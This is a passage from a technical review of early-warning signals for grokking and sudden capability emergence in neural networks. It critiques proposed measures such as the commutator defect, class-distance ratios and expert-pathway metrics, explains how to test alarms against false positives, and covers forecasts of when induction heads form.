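The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its early value and an absolute level of 20. Xu tested this rule on two-layer transformers trained on six operations modulo 97, four of which they grokked. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs on these four operations, with a mean of 1,117 steps. At learning rates of 0.003 and above, memorization and generalization overlapped, and Xu does not consider the defect predictive there.

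A follow-up by the same author, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the method to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network trained on 2,048 examples translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings reads a string of 24 parentheses and gives the nesting depth at each position.

Of the 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. In 11 of these, the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking; the other run that grokked had no alarm. Of the 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The per-run results show an alarm 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking in all 15, although the paper elsewhere counts only 14 usable lead times.

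These leads depend heavily on the definition of grokking. The main results require a sustained test accuracy of 98%. A later analysis of the same settings and seeds uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95%, and the leads become much shorter:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Mean lead, sustained 98% | Mean lead, first 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | Step 200 in all three runs | 4,733 | 800 |
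| SCAN, 0.0001 | Steps 700 to 1,700 | 5,767 | 2,033 |

Most of the original lead in these runs therefore came after test accuracy had first reached 95%. Even the shorter leads may overstate how early the warning comes, because accuracy starts to rise before it reaches 95%.

### A law built into the definition

For SCAN, the follow-up fits the relation

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18,

with an R² of 0.99. Since the exponent is greater than 1, the paper concludes that slower runs get proportionally more warning. The exponents for Dyck and modular arithmetic are 1.13 and 1.27.

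But the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two sides of the equation are related by construction. Suppose an alarm always goes off at step 1,000, whatever the network is doing. Runs that grok at steps 2,000 and 100,000 then have lead times of 1,000 and 99,000 steps. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 1.17, almost the same as for SCAN.

The fitted laws can also predict impossible leads. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, the predicted lead is about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began. The actual lead was 112,000 steps. The Dyck law likewise predicts a lead of about 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000.

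The law also can't predict the grokking time from an alarm, because solving its equation for that time can give two answers. For a SCAN alarm at step 1,000, the solutions are about step 2,600 and step 33,000.

The best test of the alarm's timing is to compare runs that differ only in their random seed:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm in three runs | Grokking time in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
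| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 4,000; 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000; 9,000; 13,500 | 44,000; 32,000; 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs with the same alarm time grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the last row, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. There are only three runs per setting, but they show no sign that the alarm time predicts when a particular network will generalize.

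### Defects in networks that never generalize

The defect also rises in networks that don't grok. In networks trained on the two arithmetic operations that never generalized, it reached 30 to 50 times its early value, well above the tenfold rise the alarm requires. It eventually rose at least 500-fold in networks that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early in training. Xu also found a comparable rise in networks that were trained on the same four operations without weight decay and did not generalize. Xu concludes that the defect can show that the loss landscape is changing, but not whether grokking will follow.

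The follow-up makes the stronger claim that the defect is a reliable warning, and reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. However, this count means only that none of the six runs grokked. The paper does not report in how many of them the defect crossed the threshold.

Xu also tried to change the defect directly. In modular arithmetic, pushing the weights in the direction of θ_AB − θ_BA had no effect on the grokking time in any of 27 runs. Restricting all updates to 16 directions prevented grokking even when the directions were random, which is unsurprising in a network with about 290,000 weights. Partially restricting the updates delayed grokking only when Xu used the main directions of the network's earlier path.

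On Dyck, a single push shortened the grokking time from about 2,900 to 1,500 steps. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeated noise led to grokking at about step 8,500. The paper calls this 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run in that experiment, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the difference is about 11%. Ordinary runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment grokked sooner, by step 7,200. The SCAN result is therefore weak evidence that a larger defect speeds up grokking.

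### When does one direction take over?

Xu links the defect to the singular values of the query and key matrices in attention. When the two largest singular values are nearly equal, small updates can rotate the corresponding directions, so the order of the updates should matter more. In one addition run, the two values were closest at step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, one value became dominant at step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100.

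The last part of this sequence did not recur in the follow-up's SCAN and Dyck runs, where the gap between the two values opened mostly after grokking. On Dyck, the gap grew from 0.03 to as much as 1.89 by the end of training, while in runs without weight decay it never exceeded 0.14. The paper attributes the late opening to weight decay simplifying a network that already generalizes. Truong likewise found that much of the fall in rank can come after grokking. Because the gap opens so late, it cannot serve as a warning of grokking on these tasks.

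A related quantity looked more promising in modular arithmetic. Xu collected the ten most recent weight changes and tracked the difference between their second and third squared singular values. This difference fell about 40-fold between memorization and grokking. It fell in all 12 runs with weight decay, but in only one of 12 runs without it, and that run grokked unusually late. However, squared singular values also fall when the updates get smaller. Shrinking every update by a factor of 6.3 would reduce the difference 40-fold even if the directions of the updates stayed the same. Dividing by the total size of the updates would separate changes in direction from changes in size.

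### Distances between classes

Golwala examines representations instead of gradients. The *inter/intra-class distance ratio* (ILDR) compares how far apart the classes are with how spread out each class is:

ILDR = mean squared distance between class centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre.

Suppose each representation is a single number and there are two classes. If one class has the values 1 and 5 and the other has 3 and 7, the centres are 3 and 5. The squared distance between the centres and the spread within each class are both 4, so the ILDR is 1. If one class instead has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 5 and 7, the centres are 2 and 6, the spread within each class is 1, and the ILDR is 16.

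Golwala computes the ratio on held-out examples and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with a mean of 950. An alarm based on the weight norm came late in all eight runs. In single runs on other tasks, the ratio's lead ranged from 400 steps for addition to 14,800 for combining permutations, with 2,900 for division.

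The lead disappeared when the network had more training data. With 40% of the pairs, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala explains that representations reorganize and accuracy rises almost together when data is plentiful. The alarm rule is probably another reason. These networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the baseline at step 3,000 came too late for any useful warning.

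Because the ILDR requires held-out examples and their labels, anyone who can compute it can also compute held-out loss and accuracy. Golwala does not test whether the ILDR warns earlier than either. In five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% by chance. Accuracy had therefore started or finished rising by then. An accuracy threshold of 5% might have given almost as much warning, and the held-out loss might have given more.

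The ratio is also slow to compute. With 1,000 examples, one measurement took as long as about 25 training steps, and Golwala puts the overhead of measuring every 100 steps at 41%. The held-out loss, by contrast, requires only the network's answers to the same examples.

All the runs used to measure the ILDR's lead grokked, so they can't show how often it gives false alarms. Golwala also changed the training settings as soon as the alarm went off. Raising the learning rate or weight decay reduced the mean grokking time from 5,567 to about 5,000 steps, while cutting weight decay to a tenth increased it to 16,267. This shows that the settings affect grokking. To show that the ILDR identifies a special moment, Golwala would have to make the same changes at other times for comparison.

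### Spectral signals from physics

According to Howe, *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives a *heat capacity* from the spectrum of a density matrix and uses it as an early-warning indicator in four settings with abrupt transitions. In physics, a density matrix describes the state of a system, and the system's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, often peaks when it changes phase. Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time or false-alarm rate and do not compare the indicator with simpler signals.

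In Howe's grokking experiments, a spectral signal that needed no labels initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. But in a preplanned confirmation test, it raised false alarms and turned out to detect mainly the experimenters' changes to training.

### Representations and the last layer

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tests Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking by dividing a network into an *encoder*, which produces the representations, and a *readout*, the last layer, which turns them into answers. In their account, a network starts in a *lazy* regime, where its representations hardly change and the readout does most of the learning. It groks when it enters a *rich* regime, where the representations reorganize. On a strict reading, representations should improve very little before test accuracy rises.

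The paper tests this with four kinds of measures that use labels but no knowledge of the algorithm:

- The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes can still be separated by flat boundaries at least half the time, after a random projection of the representations. A lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.
- *Geometric measures* describe the size and dimension of each class's cloud of representations, and how the clouds are aligned with each other.
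- *Linear probe accuracy* is the accuracy of a new, regularized readout trained on the current representations. If it exceeds the network's own accuracy, the existing readout is making poor use of them.
- *Kernel alignment* measures how well similarities between representations match the labels. It is high when inputs with the same label have similar representations and other inputs do not.

The critical dimension fell gradually in networks that learned modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had completed 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data. This is good evidence against the strict version of the lazy-to-rich account. However, these percentages include any fall that occurred before the network had fitted its training data, so part of the early fall may be due to memorization.

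Kernel alignment was higher on training data than on test data before grokking. This gap was typically largest between memorization and the start of generalization, then closed as the network grokked. It was much smaller in comparison runs modified to remove grokking. The paper gives no rule for using the gap to predict grokking and does not report how far in advance it could do so. Computing the gap also requires labelled test data.

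It would be hard to use the same thresholds on the geometric measures for both feed-forward networks and transformers. The clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional in both, but their alignment rose in one architecture and fell in the other.

In the handwritten-digit setup from *Omnigrok*, which uses enlarged starting weights and only 1,000 training images, linear probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved. The representations were therefore getting worse during the plateau, unlike those in the arithmetic networks. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both this decline and the delay in generalization disappeared. Prakash and Martin used a similar setup, as did Humayun and colleagues, so a measure that tracks the delay in these earlier experiments may not be tracking the hidden progress found in modular addition.

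### Expert pathways in a large language model

Li, Fan and Zhou, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025; conference version at ICLR 2026), looked for grokking in OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given input. An input's *pathway* is the sequence of experts it uses from layer to layer.

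Li and colleagues studied ten evenly spaced versions of the model from its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They developed two measures:

- *Pathway distance* is the number of edits needed to turn one input's sequence of experts into another's. The sequences 3, 7, 2, 5 and 3, 1, 2, 5 have a distance of 1, because replacing the 7 with a 1 makes them equal.
- *Pathway consistency* measures how similar the experts chosen in one layer are to those chosen in the next. Li and colleagues represent each layer's choice as a weighted average of the experts' own lists of numbers and compare these averages between layers.

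Li and colleagues measured the distance between different texts' pathways through a model's experts, and the consistency of each pathway. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the distance fell as different texts came to use more similar experts, and the consistency rose. Li and colleagues report that both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results in mathematics, programming, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge. Both use only training text and need very little computation compared with benchmark tests, which require extra training so that the model can follow instructions.

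Whether this counts as grokking is less certain. The model sees most texts about once, so its loss on a text can be low before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues call such texts memorized but acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalization. They describe "local grokking", in which the model memorizes different groups of texts at different times and improves on related questions later. They found no sudden improvement across all tasks.

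Li and colleagues group benchmark questions by when the model starts to answer them correctly and continues to do so, which can make the improvement look sudden. Suppose the model permanently masters ten more questions at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 100%, but its accuracy on each group of ten jumps at that group's checkpoint. Li and colleagues also match the groups to training texts with similar content, which makes the delay more informative than the jump. To show that the grouping doesn't also produce the delay, they would need to compare it with the delays between randomly matched groups.

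The pathway measures could be useful for monitoring a model without a test set, but they have no established lead time. Ten checkpoints can locate a change only to within about a tenth of the training run, and any two quantities that change steadily over the run will correlate. Li and colleagues also identify memorized texts partly by comparing each text's loss with its final value, which isn't known during training, so live monitoring would need another way to select the texts. Most networks in grokking experiments have no experts to choose between, so the measures don't apply to them.

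## How can a real warning be told from a coincidence?

A measure can change before a network groks without giving real warning. The researcher may have picked the threshold after seeing the curves, the measure may change in every run, or it may respond to a training setting that also affects grokking. Five tests help rule these out: fixing the alarm rule in advance, measuring lead time under a cap on false alarms, checking runs that never generalize, comparing the measure with forecasts that take little compute, and intervening to separate the measure from the outcome. Howe applied tests of all five kinds, and most of the signals failed at least one.

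### A perfect correlation without a warning

Suppose a researcher tries three alarms, P, Q and R, on five networks that differ only in their random seed. The numbers are invented.

| Network | Grokking time | Alarm P | Alarm Q | Alarm R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,950 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 6,950 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 11,950 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 19,950 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
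| 5 | Never | None | 1,000 | None |

Alarm P correlates perfectly with the grokking time, but it always goes off just 50 steps earlier. If test accuracy takes 500 steps to climb from chance to 0.9, P goes off after 450 of them, so it detects grokking that is already in progress.

Alarm Q has the longest median lead, 8,500 steps, but it goes off at step 1,000 whatever the network is doing, even in the fifth network, which never groks. Alarm R is the only useful one, because it puts the networks in the right order, has a median lead of 4,250 steps and does not go off in the fifth. A rank correlation cannot distinguish P from R, and Q would look best on lead time alone.

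### Setting the alarm in advance

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues developed a procedure for testing alarms on language models that get stuck repeating themselves (*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, 2026). They set each alarm's threshold on one set of responses, then keep that threshold for new responses. In the main results, the threshold is set so that at most 5% of the healthy responses in the first set trigger the alarm.

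They show why a common score, the *AUROC*, is not enough to identify a real warning. In their setting, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A rule based only on a response's length had an almost perfect AUROC, because every response stuck in a loop ran to the length limit. But the rule gave no signal until the last word fragment, when the failure was complete.

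De Negri and colleagues also compare each alarm with alarms raised at random moments. The same comparison would be useful for grokking. If a network groks at step 40,000 of a 50,000-step run, an alarm raised at a random step has an 80% chance of coming before grokking.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* is one of the few grokking papers to report both lead times and false alarms. Its method tracks the probabilities a transformer assigns to the correct answers for 100 training examples. In each short stretch of training, it fits a linear model to the changes in the distribution of these probabilities. The main alarm goes off when the linear model's error exceeds ten times its baseline for that run in two consecutive stretches.

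On new random seeds, the AUROC for separating runs that grokked from runs that did not was about 0.93. The alarms themselves did much worse:

| Alarm threshold | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that did not | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

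None of these thresholds comes close to a false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the lead of 1,068 steps is 142 to 2,426 steps. The lead is measured to the step where test accuracy reaches 99%, so accuracy may already have been rising when the alarm went off. On another group of seeds, the main alarm detected none of the runs that grokked.

The weight norm also separated runs that grokked from runs that didn't, but it failed as a warning. In a pool of 22 runs, its highest value during training separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. However, an alarm based on the norm, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 50%, detected none of the grokking runs in the test group.

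Researchers also have to define the event in advance. Howe first defined the arrival of an ability as the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score. A single outlier late in training can move that point, and the definition failed twice, so Howe switched to absolute thresholds. The timing of the measurement also matters. Truong found that an embedding's rank at the time of grokking can be several times its final value.

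### Runs that never generalize

Ecologists ran into the problem of false alarms earlier, when they looked for signs that a lake or coral reef was about to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that changed state purely by chance. When they selected only the systems that had changed, common warning signals produced more false positives.

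The fallacy in the title confuses the chance of an alarm in a run that will grok with the chance that a run with an alarm will grok. Suppose that ten of 100 runs grok, and that an alarm goes off in 80% of those ten runs and 50% of the other 90, the same rates as the main alarm in the table above. That gives eight correct alarms and 45 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms are correct.

Some false alarms are systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never undergo an abrupt transition. A measure that responds to memorization could likewise give warnings in training runs that never grok.

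Howe distinguishes three kinds of runs without the event:

- *Budget-censored* runs would have reached it with more training, so an alarm may be correct.
- *Structurally blocked* runs have learned the wrong structure.
- *Manufactured* negatives are runs that the experimenter sets up so that the ability cannot form.

The distinction matters for control runs without weight decay, which may just need more time to grok. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* included such runs in its tests of the commutator defect.

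If an alarm stays silent in all of five negative runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need 59 negative runs without an alarm. Howe requires at least five negative runs on each side of every split between training and test runs, which guards against the worst errors but is too few to show a rate below 5%.

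### Held-out loss as a baseline

For many proposed measures, the alternative that takes the least compute is the loss on held-out examples, or test loss. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) distinguishes the usual *grokking in accuracy* from *grokking in loss*, in which the test loss doesn't fall at the beginning of training but drops later.

The loss on held-out examples can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and a wrong answer a probability of 0.5. If the first rises to 0.1 and the second does not change, the loss on this example falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the network still answers wrongly. A measure computed from held-out examples and their labels, such as Golwala's distance ratio, therefore adds warning time only if it changes before the held-out loss does.

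### Forecasts from the settings alone

Another cheap forecast requires no measurement during training at all. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, predicts the grokking time from the training settings. Kataria trained feed-forward networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 configurations. Of these, 356 completed training and 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. For the runs that grokked, the grokking time is roughly proportional to

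H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network, D the fraction of the data used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17%.

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time (R² = 0.732). A version that lets the settings influence each other's effects explains 82%. Kataria tested this version by leaving out all runs with one value of a setting, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing runs. The median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. If the formula predicts grokking at step 10,000 and the median error is a factor of 1.5, about half of the runs with that forecast will grok between steps 6,700 and 15,000.

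Across runs with different settings, a measure could reach a correlation of 0.86 with the grokking time (an R² of 0.732) just by reflecting the settings, so a useful measure has to beat that figure. The norm at memorization was almost unrelated to the grokking time in the 14 runs where Kataria compared them, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

The formula has limits as a forecast. Kataria fitted it only to runs that grokked, so it predicts a grokking time even for a network that will never grok. Some of the runs had hardly any delay because the training set contained up to 97% of all pairs. The formula may also not carry over to other kinds of networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found similar laws for small transformers but reports that accurate predictions require recalibrating for each training setup.

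The formula predicts the same grokking time for every seed when the settings are identical. Kataria ran ten configurations with five seeds each and found that grokking time typically varied by 8% between seeds. The paper gives 18% as the maximum, but its table lists 68% for one fast configuration, in which only four of the five seeds grokked. A measure taken during training is most valuable if it can predict these differences.

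### Separating the measure from the outcome

A measure can warn of grokking without causing it. But if it tracks grokking only under the usual training settings, the warning may fail when those settings change. Researchers can test for this by changing the measure, the outcome or both. For example, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm, which let a network grok at a norm that ordinary training would have moved past.

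Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, separated the norm from the outcome in another way. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with an extra loss term that favored similar internal representations for training pairs in the same group. The experiments varied only how the pairs were grouped. As a further control, Howe trained networks without the extra term but forced their norm to follow the same path as in the runs that grouped pairs by sum.

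| Groups | Runs that grokked within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Pairs with the same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Pairs with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No extra term, norm copied from the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by sum raised the norm from about 50 to 105–150. Most of these networks grokked, but none of those with a copied norm did, so the norm alone could not have shown which runs would generalize. Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but it requires the same sines and cosines of a and b, which is probably why it did not prevent grokking.

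As in the clamp experiment, some of the networks with a copied norm that failed to generalize might only have needed more time. Howe states in the abstract that the relevant structure formed before generalization in all 95 runs, but 44 of those runs did not generalize within the budget, so that order could be observed in at most 51 runs.

Howe's second companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), reports that rewarding similar representations for a + b and b + a, while holding the norm down, made all five networks grok, with a median speedup of 17 times. Interventions like these gave Howe runs in which the usual relationship between the norm and the grokking time did not hold.

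### Which signals survived in 466 grokking runs?

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe used 466 existing runs to test whether a program could forecast grokking. The runs included transformers on modular arithmetic and feed-forward networks on MNIST digits, with interventions that changed the grokking time by up to about 100-fold. The program uses only the measurements up to the current step and may raise one alarm. An alarm after grokking counts as no warning. Howe chose the alarm thresholds on one set of runs, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and tested them on other runs.

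The best result came from a forecaster that combined several measures. On new seeds from the same kinds of runs, it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in structurally blocked runs. On runs trained after Howe had finalized the predictions, the lead was 18,000 steps. The paper gives no comparable lead for held-out loss, so it is unclear how much of this warning that simpler signal would have provided.

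The advantage disappeared when Howe trained the forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero because the interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary networks had not generalized, so a threshold learned from ordinary runs no longer applied. The combined forecaster also failed, because it relied on measures such as the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but was prone to false alarms in networks that resembled those about to grok.

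Howe partly solved this by combining the probe with a range of norms in which grokking is possible. Howe took this range from the companion papers rather than fitting it to the new data. The combined rule kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no run. Thresholds fitted on either arithmetic or handwritten digits did not work on the other.

On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. The blocked networks there had already formed the relevant structure, and they showed stronger signs of progress than other networks showed shortly before grokking. This is the most important negative result for the measures in the standard experiment, because nearly all the leads reported for them come from runs that eventually grokked.

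The spectral probe described earlier, with its initial lead of 34,200 steps, failed its confirmation test because it had mostly detected which networks Howe had intervened on. A test on separate runs can miss this mistake if both sets of runs contain the same interventions.

### Forecasting induction heads

Howe then used the same methods to forecast the formation of *induction heads* in small language models. These are parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current word is A, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This ability appears abruptly during training, but it is not grokking, because no long period of memorization comes before it.

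The settings already predict much of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads form after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates, where B is the number of texts per update and C is their length. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), this gives about 2,800 updates. The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is built in, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C. As with Kataria's formula, the prediction is the same for every seed.

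To forecast the differences between seeds, Howe used a known precursor, the *previous-token head*, which attends to the token just before the current one. Induction heads rely on its output. The alarm went off when the previous-token head's strength reached 0.10.

This internal signal gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time until the event, in the 30 identically configured networks described earlier. The training loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it is a real example of alarm P.

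A precursor can also be compared with a constant forecast, which gives every network the same interval. The networks all learned the ability within 1,750 steps of one another, so a single interval of that width would have covered them all. Howe used half of the networks to set the width of the forecast intervals and the other half to test them. Intervals 300 steps wide covered all 15 test networks, so the precursor made the forecast about six times more precise. Early gradual improvement in the ability itself did not help predict when a network would learn it (rank correlation −0.03).

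Howe tested this rule, unchanged, on two new configurations. It held for all ten networks with a wider architecture and less repetition in the text, and for nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between alarm and event more than doubled, so a fixed lead of 975 steps does not hold in general.

Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event. Howe replaced the fixed lead with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, which covered all five networks at a new learning rate. The new rule is more general but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it places the event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a range nearly as wide as the constant interval for the original networks.

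### A language built to cause false alarms

False alarms were unlikely in the original language because the previous token was useful only for continuing repetitions. Howe had trained ten networks on text without repetition, where induction heads have no use, and none of them formed a previous-token head either.

Howe therefore built a language in which the token before the current one helps to predict the next token even without repetition. Training on this language favored the precursor even in networks that could not develop induction heads. The original alarm went off in all ten of the networks blocked in this way. Howe had predicted these false alarms before running the experiment.

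The repaired alarm goes off only when the same evaluation shows both the previous-token head and some early improvement at continuing repeated text. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn the ability, the alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. A precursor may form for several reasons, so an alarm is safer if it also requires early signs of the ability itself.

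Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified because the repaired rule raised no alarms in 33 manufactured negatives across all the experiments. By the calculation above, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so it is encouraging but does not establish a rate below 5%.

Published models could not provide an independent test of forecasts for individual seeds. Howe examined seven sets of them, from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and the precursor appeared before the ability in all seven. But there was only one run per configuration, and the five Pythia sets, which used the same batch size and text length, all acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens.

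The study is a single-author preprint, and its forecasting experiments used small networks, mostly two-layer ones trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded the predictions in advance in a public code repository, which makes later changes easier to detect, but did not file them with an outside registry. The forecasts cover one ability, whose precursor researchers had already identified. Most abilities have no known precursor, and a developer who trains a single large model has no other seeds to calibrate the forecast and no blocked runs to measure false alarms.
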